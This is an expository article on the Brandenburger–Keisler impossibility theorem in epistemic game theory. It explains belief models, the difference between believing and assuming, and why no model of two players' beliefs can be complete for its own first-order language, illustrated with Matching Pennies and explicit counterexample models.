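# The impossibility of complete belief models in game theory

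## Belief models and why game theorists want complete ones

The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox is a puzzle about what the players in a game can believe about each other. It concerns two players, Ann and Bob, and the following arrangement of their beliefs:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

A player assumes something when it is their strongest belief, the one from which all their other beliefs follow. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. This is impossible, because if Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, it follows that she does not, and if she does not, it follows that she does. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler used this contradiction to prove that every model of two players' beliefs about each other has a gap, a statement that the players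 can think about and that could be true, but that no player in the model assumes. Brandenburger, a game theorist at New York University, and Keisler, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, presented the work at conferences in Bologna and Stony Brook in the summer of 1999 and published it in *Studia Logica* in 2006.

An earlier wording of the statement did not use the notion of an assumption. In *The Power of Paradox*, a survey of work on players' beliefs, Brandenburger (2001) wrote "believes" instead of "assumes", and gave Bob "a false belief about Ann" instead of a wrong assumption. Brandenburger called the verbal argument "a bit slippery". One problem is that Bob can hold many beliefs about Ann at once. If he is also mistaken about, say, which move she will make, then he has a false belief about her for that reason alone, and Ann can believe that he has one without contradicting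 herself. The later version avoids this problem by referring to one particular belief of Bob's, his strongest.

### Why games call for beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists call a player rational when the player picks a strategy with the highest expected payoff. That expectation is calculated from the probabilities the player assigns to the others' choices so, as Brandenburger points out, whether Ann is rational depends on what she believes about Bob's choice. Whether Ann thinks Bob is rational depends in turn on what she thinks he believes about her choice. Asking whether Ann thinks that Bob thinks she is rational adds another layer, and there is no natural place to stop. The traditional description of a game lists the rules and payoffs but not these beliefs. Epistemic game theory, which took shape as a research program in the 1980s, adds them to the description.

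A small game, Matching Pennies, shows the layers. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. If Ann expects heads from Bob, she should show heads. But heads is a good choice for Bob only if he expects tails from her.

Recording what Ann thinks Bob will show and, separately, what she thinks he expects is not enough to determine whether she believes he is rational. Suppose she thinks Bob either expects heads and shows tails, or expects tails and shows heads, so that he is rational either way. Now suppose she thinks he either expects heads and shows heads, or expects tails and shows tails, so that he is irrational either way. In both cases, she thinks he could show either side and could expect either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) and Siniscalchi's *Epistemic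 Game Theory* (2007) both make the general point that a model has to match each choice with the belief that goes with it in order to say that one player believes another is rational.

The layers of belief never end, so they can't be written out one by one. John Harsanyi introduced the standard solution in 1967–68. Each player has a set of *types*, and each type comes with beliefs about the other player's choice and type. Bob's type determines what he believes about Ann, so a belief about Bob's type is also a belief about his beliefs, and any number of further layers can be derived in the same way. Most of game theory uses *type structures*, in which these beliefs are probabilities. Brandenburger and Keisler use a simpler model, in which a player either considers something possible or rules it out.

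### The parts of a belief model

A *belief model* starts with a set of states for Ann and a set of states for Bob. A player's *state* is a full description of that player, covering what the player believes about the other and, if the model includes strategies, which strategy the player chooses. A player's *type* is the state without the strategy.

The model also has two *possibility relations*. Ann's relation specifies, for each of her states, which states of Bob she considers possible when she is in it, and Bob's relation does the same for him. In symbols, Pᵃ(x, y) means that state x of Ann considers state y of Bob possible. (States do not literally consider anything, of course. It is shorthand for what a player in that state does, and the literature uses it throughout.)

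Two definitions carry most of the weight:

- State x *believes* a set Y of Bob's states if every state that x considers possible lies in Y, that is, {y : Pᵃ(x, y)} ⊆ Y.
- State x *assumes* Y if the states that x considers possible are exactly the members of Y, that is, {y : Pᵃ(x, y)} = Y.

The same definitions apply with Ann and Bob exchanged. Someone who considers only rain and snow possible assumes "rain or snow". The same person also believes "rain, snow or hail", because it includes both possibilities, but does not assume it, because they don't consider hail possible. So in each state, a player assumes exactly one set and believes every set that contains it. Brandenburger and Keisler credit I. L. Humberstone, who analyzed this notion in logic in 1987 under the name "all and only".

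Bob's assumption is wrong when Ann's actual state lies outside the set that Bob's state assumes.

The possibility relations have to meet two weak conditions. First, in every state, a player must consider at least one state of the other player possible. Otherwise a model could contain a player who has ruled out everything and therefore believes every statement, including contradictions. Second, in at least one of her states, Ann must rule out at least one of Bob's states, and likewise for Bob. In such a state, Ann assumes less than the full set of Bob's states. She believes the full set without assuming it, so belief and assumption are always distinct notions.

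The definition does not cover Ann's beliefs about herself. One can add relations for those beliefs, and the impossibility theorem holds with or without them.

A *language* specifies which sets of states the players can think about. It is a collection of statements about the players, and each statement defines the set of states at which it is true. Brandenburger and Keisler use statements from first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", applied to the model's relations. For example, "Bob considers every state of Ann possible" defines the set of Bob's states that fit that description, which may be empty.

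A model is *complete* for a language if, for every statement in the language that is true at some state, some state of the other player assumes it. The requirement runs in both directions, Ann about Bob and Bob about Ann. It skips statements that are true nowhere, since a state that assumed one would have to consider nothing possible. When a statement is true at some state and no state of the other player assumes it, the model has a *hole* there. If no state of the other player even believes the statement, it is a *big hole*. (Logicians use "complete" for other things, such as a proof system that can derive every valid formula. Brandenburger and Keisler note that "assumption-complete" would describe their notion better, and then keep the short word.)

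With these definitions the theorem becomes short: no belief model is complete for its own first-order language.

### Matching Pennies as a belief model

Brandenburger and Keisler illustrate the definitions with a model of Matching Pennies. Ann's strategies are U and D, and Bob's are L and R. Their formal treatment does not use the payoffs, so we can keep the roles from above and read U and L as heads and D and R as tails. Ann has two types, vᵃ and wᵃ, and Bob has two, vᵇ and wᵇ. Each player therefore has four states, one for each pair of a strategy and a type. Ann's are (U, vᵃ), (D, vᵃ), (U, wᵃ) and (D, wᵃ).

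A player's beliefs depend only on the player's type, so (U, vᵃ) and (D, vᵃ) assume the same set. Each of the four types considers a single state of the other player possible. Type vᵃ of Ann assumes {(L, vᵇ)}, so she is certain that Bob plays L and has type vᵇ. Type wᵇ of Bob assumes {(U, vᵃ)}.

In the state (U, vᵃ, R, wᵇ), Ann plays U and has type vᵃ, while Bob plays R and has type wᵇ. Ann is certain that Bob plays L. U is her best reply to L because she wants the coins to match, so she is rational, but she is wrong about both Bob's choice and his type. Bob is certain, correctly, that Ann plays U and has type vᵃ. R is his best reply to U because he wants the coins to differ, so he is also rational, and he wins.

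Bob is certain that Ann is of type vᵃ, and type vᵃ is certain that Bob plays L. So Bob believes, correctly, that Ann mistakenly believes he plays L. Whether Ann believes Bob is rational depends on what type vᵇ expects her to play, because she thinks he is of that type and plays L. If vᵇ expects D, then L is a good choice and she believes he is rational; if vᵇ expects U, she believes he is irrational. The model must therefore specify what vᵇ believes, even though Bob is not of that type, because Ann thinks he is.

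Suppose for now that the players can think about any set of states. This model is then incomplete. Bob's four states have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty subsets. Ann has two types, and each assumes one set, so they assume at most two of the 15 and leave at least 13 holes. The same count applies to Bob's beliefs about Ann.

Some of the missing assumptions are about as ordinary as a belief can be:

| Statement about Bob | Bob's states that fit it | Type vᵃ of Ann | Does any type of Ann assume it? |
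|---|---|---|---|
| Bob plays L and has type vᵇ | (L, vᵇ) | assumes it | yes |
| Bob plays L | (L, vᵇ), (L, wᵇ) | believes it | no |
| Bob plays R | (R, vᵇ), (R, wᵇ) | does not believe it | no |
| Bob plays L or R | all four | believes it | no |

The second row is a hole because an Ann who assumed only "Bob plays L" would have to be unsure of his type, and every type of Ann in this model is certain of both what Bob plays and his type. The last row is a hole for the same reason. No type of Ann is unsure what Bob will do, which is odd because people recommend playing this game at random so that the opponent can't predict the move.

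Ann's two types together consider at most two of Bob's four states possible. That leaves at least two states that neither type considers possible, so neither type believes that Bob is in the first, that he is in the second, or that he is in one of the two. At least three of the 13 holes are therefore statements that no type of Ann can even believe.

### Why anyone wants a complete model

A hole in a belief model is not necessarily a mistake. The model describes one possible situation between the players, and Brandenburger insists that it doesn't predict how they must play or what they must believe. The players may also share a history or conventions that rule out certain beliefs for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such exclusions "substantive assumptions", meaning assumptions about the players that go beyond what the mathematics of belief requires of every model. "Assumption"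 here has its everyday sense. A modeler who writes down two types per player makes a great many of these assumptions, and can easily do so without noticing.

Players' beliefs can change the outcome of a game. Brandenburger gives an example in which Ann and Bob want the same thing. Ann moves first and can end the game, giving both players 2. If she continues, Bob can end it, giving both 1. If he also continues, Ann moves again, and both get 0 if she ends the game or 3 if she continues. Obviously, they should both continue at every move.

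Brandenburger then gives a model with one type for each player in which they do not. Ann is convinced that Bob would end the game at his turn, which would leave her with 1, so she ends it at once and both players get 2. Bob is convinced that Ann will do this. He also believes that if she did continue, she would end the game at her second turn and leave him with 0, so he would rather stop at his own turn and take 1. Both players are rational, each believes the other is, each believes that the other believes it, and so on at every level.

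Bob's fallback view looks perverse because it has Ann giving up a sure 2 to collect 0. If she continues, surely she is aiming for the 3. Bob's belief that Ann is rational should lead him to that conclusion, but it doesn't because the model is too small. To believe that Ann is rational, in Brandenburger's treatment, Bob must regard every state in which she acts rationally as infinitely more likely than any state in which she does not. The model contains only one version of Ann, and she expects Bob to stop. Continuing is irrational for her whatever she plans to do afterwards, so both ways of continuing are among the irrational states, and Bob may rank them as he pleases.

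The prediction changes if we add a second type of Ann, one who expects Bob to continue. Continuing twice is rational for this type, since she expects it to give her 3, while stopping at once gives her a sure 2. Bob must now rank "she continues and plans to continue again" above "she continues and then gives up the 3". So if she continues, he will too, and an Ann who believes he is rational can foresee this and go for the 3. The payoffs and the players' rationality are the same as before, so the change comes from adding a type that Ann does not have in the original story.

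Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, study the general effect of ruling out certain beliefs. Players who do so may be unable to make sense of a move they have just seen, which can allow outcomes that would be impossible if the context had ruled out no beliefs.

A theorist could repair each model by hand, adding types until the odd results go away. A complete model makes this unnecessary because it already contains every belief Bob might need to attribute to Ann. Several justifications of standard predictions in game theory, including two that support backward induction (solving a game from its last move to its first), require players who could hold any belief, in some suitable sense of "any". Siniscalchi observes that theorists who use a very large type structure for this kind of analysis often do so because it is complete.

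Another, more philosophical reason leads more directly to the impossibility theorem. The analyst who builds a belief model can describe it in first-order logic and state any number of beliefs about its states. Brandenburger and Keisler ask why the players should not be able to do the same. Ann and Bob may be game theorists themselves. Allowing only the analyst to use this language would give the analyst a "privileged" position that nothing about the game seems to justify.

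Brandenburger specifies that the players have the model but do not know which state of it is the true one, so they know less than the analyst. Belief models are meant to allow for players who are wrong about each other's choices. If the players knew the true state, each would know the other's actual choice, and rational players would always end up with strategies that are best replies to each other (a Nash equilibrium). At the state described above, Ann would see that Bob is playing R and switch to D, Bob would see that and switch to L, and they would never settle on a pair of choices in Matching Pennies.

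Even so, the argument from the analyst's position seems weaker than the one from the coordination game. It makes a good case that the players can *think about* whatever the analyst can state. Completeness also requires that, for each such statement that is true somewhere in the model, some possible player believes exactly that about the other player and nothing stronger. It is not obvious that such a player exists just because players can entertain the thought. The coordination game needed one more type of Ann, while treating players and analyst equally requires a type for every satisfiable statement in first-order logic, and no belief model can supply all of these.

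## Choosing how complete a model should be, and counting its states

Brandenburger says that whether complete models exist depends on how complete we require them to be, so a model builder has to decide that first. We could settle for belief instead of assumption, require assumption for only one of the players, or keep it for both and restrict the language. Each choice changes how many types the model needs, and in several cases we can tell whether a complete model exists by comparing that number with the number of types the model can have. Until we come to languages, we will let the players think about any set of states, whether or not anyone could describe it.

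### Every set can be believed

Brandenburger and Keisler call a model *weakly complete* if it has no big holes, meaning that for every non-empty set of one player's states, some type of the other player believes that set.

This requires only one type of Ann for each of Bob's states. A type that believes a set with only one member must be certain that Bob is in that state, so Ann needs a different type for each state. These types are enough, because a type that is certain of one state also believes every set that contains it. For example, if Bob has four states, four types of Ann are enough to believe all 15 non-empty subsets.

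Even so, no finite version of Matching Pennies is weakly complete. Bob has two strategies, so he has twice as many states as types, and Ann needs at least twice as many types as Bob. By the same reasoning, Bob needs at least twice as many types as Ann. Both can be true only if each player has infinitely many types. Brandenburger and Keisler therefore use infinite sets of types and match each player's types one for one with the other player's states, which is possible because doubling an infinite set does not make it larger.

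For example, suppose each player has types 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ann's type 2k is certain that Bob plays L and has type k, and her type 2k + 1 is certain that he plays R and has type k. Bob's types follow the same rule, with U and D in place of L and R. Ann's type 5 is then certain that Bob plays R and has type 2, and Bob's type 2 is certain that Ann plays U and has type 1. For every state of either player, exactly one type of the other player is certain of it, so the model is weakly complete.

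It is also a strange model, because nobody is ever unsure of anything. "Bob plays L" is still a hole, and so is every other set with more than one member. The higher layers of belief are odd too. Each layer at least halves the type's number, so the chain from any type eventually reaches type 0 (from Ann's type 5 it runs through Bob's type 2, Ann's type 1 and Bob's type 0). The two types numbered 0 are certain of each other, and certain that the other shows heads. So at a high enough layer, every player in the model believes that the other believes, and so on, that everyone shows heads. A different matching would avoid this pattern, but weak completeness allows it because weak completeness only concerns beliefs about states already in the model.

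A model can be a little more complete without running out of types. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, match each player's types with all subsets of the other player's states that are smaller than a fixed size, for example all the finite ones. An infinite list of states has only as many finite subsets as it has members, so there are enough types. Ann can now be unsure whether Bob has type 3 or type 8. She still can't assume "Bob plays L", because that is true at infinitely many states, one for each of his types.

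### One player can assume every set

The direct way to let Ann assume any set is to give her one type for each non-empty set of Bob's states, and to let that type consider possible exactly the states in that set. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model with this property *semi-complete* for Ann.

In Matching Pennies, if Bob keeps his two types and four states, Ann needs 2⁴ − 1 = 15 types, one for each nonempty set of his states. With two strategies, she then has 30 states. One of her types assumes "Bob plays L" and has no opinion about his type. Another considers all four of his states possible. The method works for any set of types for Bob, whatever those types believe about Ann. In the coordination game, the method would also have supplied the missing type, an Ann who expects Bob to continue.

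But Ann now has 30 states instead of four, so Bob's two types leave at least 1,073,741,821 holes, up from at least 13.

Suppose we give Bob the types he needs to fill these holes. Ann's 15 types then no longer cover all the sets of his states, so we have to extend her types again:

| Step | Types the player needs | States, with two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 2 | 4 |
| Ann can assume every set of Bob's states | 2⁴ − 1 = 15 | 30 |
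| Bob can assume every set of Ann's 30 states | 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 | 2,147,483,646 |
| Ann can assume every set of Bob's new states | a number with about 646 million digits | twice as many |

Every row is a good model for the player who has just received new types. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that the difficulty with complete models is "intrinsically multi-player", since it appears only when each player has to cover the other.

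### Both players can assume every set

Unlike with weak completeness, making the model infinite doesn't help here. Brandenburger and Keisler give a short proof, which they credit to a 2003 paper by Brandenburger.

One of the two players has at most as many states as the other. Say it is Ann (if it is Bob, swap the names). In each of her states, Ann assumes exactly one set of Bob's states, so she can assume at most as many sets as she has states, and therefore at most as many as Bob has states. But Bob has more non-empty sets of states than he has states, so there is at least one that Ann never assumes.

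By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members, even if it is infinite. To see why, suppose each of Bob's states is matched with a set of his states, and no set is left out. Collect all the states that do not belong to the set they are matched with. This collection is also a set of Bob's states, so some state r is matched with it. If r belongs to the collection, then by the rule for collecting states it does not belong to the set it is matched with, which is the collection. If r does not belong to the collection, then it meets the rule and so does belong. Both cases are contradictions, so the matching must have left a set out.

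The subsets counted in Cantor's theorem include the empty set, which no state has to assume. The conclusion still holds without it if Bob has at least two states. He does, because in every belief model there is a state in which Ann rules out one of his states but considers another possible.

The proof gives little information about which belief is missing. It might be a set of states with nothing in common, and it is hard to see why a game theorist should mind if that set is never Ann's strongest belief in the model. Tohmé's *On the relationship between awareness and completeness in possibility models* connects the gap with the players' awareness, and proves that a model of this kind is incomplete if and only if there is unawareness of some non-empty event. Unawareness seems a natural way to think about a set that nobody could describe, but it fits less well with the first-order theorem,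 where the gaps are statements that the players can think about.

Game theorists use type structures that they call complete, which may look like a counterexample to the impossibility result. *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023) calls a structure complete if every conditional belief a player can hold about the basic uncertainty and the other player's type is the belief of some type. (Conditional beliefs include what the player would believe after learning something new.) The paper notes that a structure is not complete if any player has only finitely many types. Even if Ann is only unsure whether Bob plays L or R, she could give L any probability from 0 to 1, and each probability needs its own type.

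Complete structures do not contradict Cantor's theorem, because they do not let a player hold a belief for every set of states. Brandenburger and Keisler point out that theorists who prove results with complete structures make topological assumptions, which concern which states are close to each other. In effect, these assumptions restrict the language in which players form their beliefs.

### Both players can assume every statement in a countable language

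If the trouble comes from sets that nobody can describe, one remedy is to count only the sets that the players have statements for. Roy and Pacuit, in *Of what one cannot speak, must one pass over in silence?*, recommend this for a related problem. They ask whether there is a universal structure, one that contains a counterpart for every state of every other structure of the same kind. No universal structure exists if a state and its counterpart have to agree about every set of states, however complex, but one does exist if they only have to agree about the statements of a standard logic of knowledge and belief. This shows that the answer can depend on the language, but it does not settle our question, because universality is a different property from completeness and the logic that Roy and Pacuit use has no symbol for "assumes".

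A collection is *countable* if we can list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on. A statement is a finite string of symbols, so a language with finitely or countably many symbols has countably many statements. These statements define at most countably many sets of states, and a model with infinitely many states has enough for a different state to assume each set. The argument from Cantor's theorem rules out completeness only when one player has fewer states than there are non-empty sets for that player to assume.

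Suppose that in Matching Pennies the players can think only about which side of the coin the other shows. Ann has three statements to cover, "Bob plays L", "Bob plays R" and "Bob plays L or R". Any other statement is equivalent to one of these or is a contradiction. Ann's types 1, 2 and 3 assume these statements in that order, and Bob has three types built the same way. Each player now has six states, and the model is complete for this language. It contains all three ordinary beliefs about Bob's choice that were missing from the original model with two types.

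Brandenburger and Keisler show that the same approach works for any countable language that does not mention the possibility relations, as long as both players have infinitely many states. They fix the states and the language before choosing the players' beliefs. They then assign to each of Ann's states a non-empty set of Bob's states that the language can define, using every such set at least once. In each state, Ann considers exactly the members of the assigned set possible. They construct Bob's beliefs in the same way. The language can name every strategy and each of infinitely many types, as long as the choice of beliefs does not change which states a statement describes.

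This is no longer true once the players can talk about each other's beliefs. Suppose we add the statement "Ann is unsure what Bob will play" to the earlier model with three types each. It is true only of Ann's type 3. None of Bob's types assumes it, or even believes it, because each of them considers it possible that Ann has type 1.

We can add a type 4 of Bob that assumes "Ann is unsure what Bob will play". But this adds a state in which Bob plays L, so we have to adjust Ann's type 1 to include it, and likewise for her other two types. Ann can also think about a new statement, "Bob assumes that Ann is unsure what he will play", so she needs a type 4 that assumes this. That type is certain that Bob has type 4 but unsure what he will play. "Ann is unsure what Bob will play" is now true of two of her types, so Bob's type 4 no longer assumes it.

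We can repair this by letting Bob's type 4 also consider Ann's new states possible, and then look for the next gap. There are infinitely many types, so we will never run out of them. But we can't determine by counting types whether the repairs ever become consistent with each other.

The problem can be solved for one player. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that if the players have at most countably many strategies, there is a model with countably many states in which Ann can assume every first-order statement that is true of some state of Bob, including statements about his beliefs and hers. They start with an infinite model that is semi-complete for Ann, so she can assume every set of Bob's states. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a standard result in logic, this model has a countable part in which the same first-order sentences are true. For each first-order statement about Bob, the sentence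 "if this statement is true of some state of Bob, then some state of Ann assumes it" is also first-order, so it remains true in the countable model.

Requiring the same of Bob hardly changes the numbers, since each player has countably many statements to cover and countably many states to cover them with. Brandenburger and Keisler's impossibility theorem still rules out every such model, so its proof must use the content of particular statements about beliefs and not only count them.

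## Proving that a hole exists and finding where it is

Brandenburger and Keisler's main theorem is that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, however many states or relations it has. In this language, "every" and "some" range over states, not sets of states.

The proof relies on one statement about Ann, the *diagonal formula* D, which stands for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". If D is true at some state, a complete model needs a state of Bob in which he assumes D and a state of Ann in which she believes that he assumes D. No such state of Ann can exist. If D is true at no state, the model has a hole at a simpler statement.

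### The diagonal formula

In symbols, the formula is

D(x) = ∀y [Pᵃ(x, y) → ¬Pᵇ(y, x)].

That is, for every state y of Bob, if Ann's state x considers y possible, then y does not consider x possible. (This D has nothing to do with Ann's strategy D in Matching Pennies.)

This formula stands for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Its right-hand part, ¬Pᵇ(y, x), means that Ann's actual state x lies outside the set that Bob assumes in state y, so his assumption is wrong. The rest of the formula requires this to hold in every state of Bob that Ann considers possible, which is what it means for her to believe it.

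Brandenburger and Keisler point out that D does not have the form "x believes φ(y)", even though its English version uses the word "believes". In that form, φ would have to be a statement about Bob alone, but whether Bob's assumption is wrong also depends on Ann. If he assumes that she plays heads, he is right if she does and wrong if she plays tails. So x appears twice in the formula, once as the state that has beliefs about Bob and once as the state that Bob may or may not have ruled out.

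The English version of D is not quite exact, because D compares Bob's assumption with Ann's actual state, whether or not she knows which state that is. If Ann were mistaken about her own state, D could be true of her without her having the thought it stands for. This does not affect the theorem, because D is a first-order formula however we read it, and a complete model must let Bob assume D if it is true of at least one of Ann's states.

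### Why Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D

Brandenburger and Keisler prove that Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D. They also give the proof in English, using "sees" to mean "considers possible". D then becomes "Ann believes that Bob cannot see her".

Suppose that Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then every Bob she sees assumes D, so he sees exactly those states of Ann in which she believes that Bob cannot see her. So he sees the actual Ann if and only if she believes that Bob cannot see her.

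- **Suppose she does.** Ann sees at least one Bob, because every state considers some state of the other player possible. By her belief, this Bob cannot see her. But he sees every Ann who believes that Bob cannot see her, and she is one of them, so he does see her. This is a contradiction.
- **Suppose she does not.** Then Ann sees some Bob who sees her. But he sees only those Anns who believe that Bob cannot see them, so she does believe it. This is also a contradiction.

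The two cases use different parts of the meaning of "assumes". The second case needs only that Bob believes D, which means that D is true of every Ann he sees. The first case also needs the converse, that he sees every Ann of whom D is true, and belief does not guarantee this. If we replace "assumes" with "believes", the first contradiction disappears. An Ann who believes that Bob believes D is then possible, and one of the models below contains such an Ann.

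The proof also doesn't need Ann to have any beliefs about her own beliefs. The verbal version of the paradox in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the step that if Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then "by introspection" she believes that she believes it. The formal proof has no such step, so denying that people have this insight into their own minds does not remove the contradiction. Yamada (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. "Bob assumes D" can be true, but Ann cannot believe it as long as her beliefs are consistent, whether or not she has introspection.

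This gives us a hole whenever D is true of some state of Ann. If no state of Bob assumes D, there is a hole at D. If some state of Bob assumes D, then "Bob assumes D" is true at that state but no state of Ann believes it, so there is a big hole at "Bob assumes D". The remaining case is a model in which D is true of no state of Ann.

### What happens if D is true nowhere

Such models exist. Suppose Ann and Bob have two states each:

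- a1 considers b1 and b2 possible, and a2 considers only b2 possible.
- b1 considers a1 and a2 possible, and b2 considers only a2 possible.

Here a1 and b1 consider each other possible, and so do a2 and b2. D is therefore false at both of Ann's states, so completeness does not require anyone to assume it.

But the model has a hole at another statement, "Bob rules out nothing." This is true in b1, where Bob considers both of Ann's states possible, and false in b2. Ann could believe it only in a state where she considers b1 alone possible, and she has no such state.

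We could add a state of Ann that does, then a state of Bob that is certain of the new Ann, and so on. Brandenburger and Keisler show that after a few such steps D must become true of some state. Their lemma is that if a state x₁ of Ann considers every state of Bob possible, and a state x₂ of Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing, then D is true of x₂. The states x₁ and x₂ may be the same.

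Suppose D is false of x₂. Then x₂ considers possible some state y₂ of Bob that also considers x₂ possible. We can now work through the layers of x₂'s belief by going back and forth between the two states:

1. x₂ considers y₂ possible, so y₂ believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing.
2. y₂ considers x₂ possible, so x₂ believes that Bob rules out nothing.
3. x₂ considers y₂ possible, so y₂ rules out nothing.
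4. Since y₂ considers every state of Ann possible, its belief from step 1 must be true of every state of Ann. So all of them, including x₁, believe that Bob rules out nothing.
5. x₁ considers every state of Bob possible, so no state of Bob rules out anything.

This contradicts the condition on belief models that Bob must rule out at least one of Ann's states in at least one of his own, so D is true of x₂.

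### Six tests for a belief model

Brandenburger and Keisler combine the two lemmas to prove a sharper theorem, that every belief model has a hole at one of six statements. We can therefore find a hole in any model we build by checking the statements in order and stopping at the first one the model fails.

| Test | Statement | What the model needs in order to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement that is true of every state | A state of Ann that assumes it about Bob, and a state of Bob that assumes it about Ann |
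| 2 | Bob rules out nothing | A state of Ann that believes it |
| 3 | Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing | A state of Bob that believes it |
| 4 | Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing | A state of Ann that believes it |
| 5 | D: Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong | A state of Bob that assumes it |
| 6 | Bob assumes D | A state of Ann that believes it |

No model passes all six tests. To pass test 1, a model needs a state of Bob that considers all of Ann's states possible, so "Bob rules out nothing" is true of that state. If a state of Ann believes this, the statement in test 3 is true of her, and if a state of Bob believes that statement, the statement in test 4 is true of him. A state of Ann that passes test 4 has the belief that x₂ has in the lemma, and we already have an x₁ from test 1, so D is true somewhere. If a state of Bob assumes D, then "Bob assumes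 D" is also true somewhere, but we know that no state of Ann can believe it, so the model fails test 6.

By the same reasoning, the statement in the first failed test is true at some state, so the failure is a hole and not a statement that nobody needs to assume. If the model fails test 2, 3, 4 or 6, the hole is a big hole. All six statements are first-order and use no relations except the two possibility relations. The theorem about first-order languages follows, and adding more relations to a model can't make it complete.

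Most of the models we have seen fail test 1. In the original model of Matching Pennies, every type is certain of a single state, so no type considers every state possible. The infinite model with numbered types fails for the same reason. Another model gives Ann 15 types so that she can assume every set of Bob's states. Ann passes her half of test 1 in that model, but Bob fails his half unless one of his two types considers all 30 of Ann's states possible.

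Failing test 1 is not very informative, since we can usually pass it by giving each player a type that rules out nothing.

### A model that passes five tests

The following model has three states for each player and no strategies.

| Ann's state | Considers possible | Bob's state | Considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1, b2, b3 | b1 | a1, a2, a3 |
| a2 | b1 | b2 | a2 |
| a3 | b2 | b3 | a3 |

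We can run the tests by working out where each statement is true:

1. a1 considers all of Bob's states possible, and b1 considers all of Ann's possible. The model passes.
2. "Bob rules out nothing" is true only of b1. Ann's state a2 considers only b1 possible, so she believes it.
3. "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing" is therefore true of a2. It is false of a1 and a3, who both consider b2 possible. Bob's state b2 considers only a2 possible, so he believes it.
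4. "Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing" is true of b2 and of no other state of Bob. Ann's state a3 considers only b2 possible, so she believes it.
5. D is false of a1 and a2, because both consider b1 possible and b1 considers both of them possible. It is true of a3, who considers only b2 possible, because b2 has ruled her out. So D picks out the set {a3}, and b3 assumes exactly this set.
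6. "Bob assumes D" is true only of b3. To believe it, a state of Ann would have to consider only b3 possible. None does, and the model fails.

Ann does consider b3 possible in state a1, so she can imagine that Bob assumes D. She is never certain of it.

The model passes five tests but is still far from complete. Each of the six states has a first-order description that fits no other state of the same player, so the players can think about all seven non-empty sets of each other's states. Across their three states, each player assumes only three of these sets, which leaves four holes on each side. The definition of a belief model treats Ann and Bob alike, so we can find one of these holes by swapping them in the list of tests. "Ann rules out nothing" is true only of a1, and Bob is not certain of a1 in any of his states, so the model fails test 2 of the swapped list.

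### Trying to repair the model

The belief missing from test 6 looks easy to add. We can give Ann a fourth state, a4, that considers only b3 possible, and let b1 consider a4 possible too, so that b1 still rules out nothing.

In the new state a4, Ann is certain that Bob is in b3, and in b3 Bob is certain that Ann is in a3. Bob is therefore wrong about her in the only state she considers possible for him, so D is true of a4 as well as a3. D now picks out {a3, a4}, but in b3 Bob still assumes only {a3}. He no longer assumes D in b3, and he doesn't assume it in any other state, so the model now fails test 5.

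The model does contain the configuration in which "believes" replaces "assumes". In state b3, Bob believes D, because D is true of a3, the only state of Ann's that he considers possible. In state a4, Ann is certain that Bob is in b3, so she believes that Bob believes D.

We could next let b3 consider both a3 and a4 possible, so that he assumes {a3, a4}. His assumption is then right about a4, who considers only b3 possible, so D is no longer true of her and shrinks back to {a3}. Again nobody assumes D, and now nobody even believes it, because b3 considers a4 possible.

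We could also add a fourth state of Bob, b4, who is certain of a3, and let a1 consider b4 possible. Then Bob can assume D again, but the model fails test 6, as it did at the start:

| Model | States where D is true | Who assumes D? | First failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states each | a3 | b3 | 6: no state of Ann is certain of b3 |
| Add a4, certain of b3 | a3, a4 | nobody | 5 |
| Let b3 consider a3 and a4 possible | a3 | nobody | 5 |
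| Add b4, certain of a3 | a3 | b4 | 6: no state of Ann is certain of b4 |

The first repair added the missing Ann, who is certain of b3. Any particular belief about a model's existing states can be added by enlarging the model. But completeness concerns the formula D, and adding the believer changes the set that D picks out.

A lemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which follows an idea of Abramsky and Zvesper, shows why no cleverer repair will work. Suppose that in some state Ann believes that Bob assumes a statement X about her. Then X is true of her in that state exactly when D is false of her. If X is true of her, every Bob she considers possible assumes X and so considers her possible, which makes D false. If D is false of her, some Bob she considers possible also considers her possible. Since he assumes X, X must be true of her.

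This holds for any X, and it is usually harmless. In the first repair, a4 believes that Bob assumes {a3}, which does not include her, so D is true of her. In the second, she believes that Bob assumes {a3, a4}, which does include her, so D is false of her. A contradiction arises only when X is D itself, because D would then have to be true of her exactly when it is false of her.

The failure occurs only with statements of this kind. Yamada proves that in a logic with one agent and an operator for consistent belief but none for assumption, the agent can believe any statement that is true in some model. The proof uses the same repair, which starts with a state where the statement is true and adds a new state at which the agent considers only the first one possible. In that logic, a statement's truth at a state depends only on that state and the states reachable from it through the possibility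 relation. The old states do not lead to the new one, so the statement stays true.

Whether Bob assumes D also depends on the states he has ruled out, because to assume D he must not rule out any state where D is true. Adding a4 made "Bob assumes D" false at b3 because D is true at a4, but Bob rules out a4 at b3.

### Why the sixth test is needed

The model in which Ann and Bob have three states each shows that we cannot drop test 6 and still be sure of finding a hole. Brandenburger and Keisler show this for any choice of strategies, with a model in which Bob can assume every non-empty set of Ann's states.

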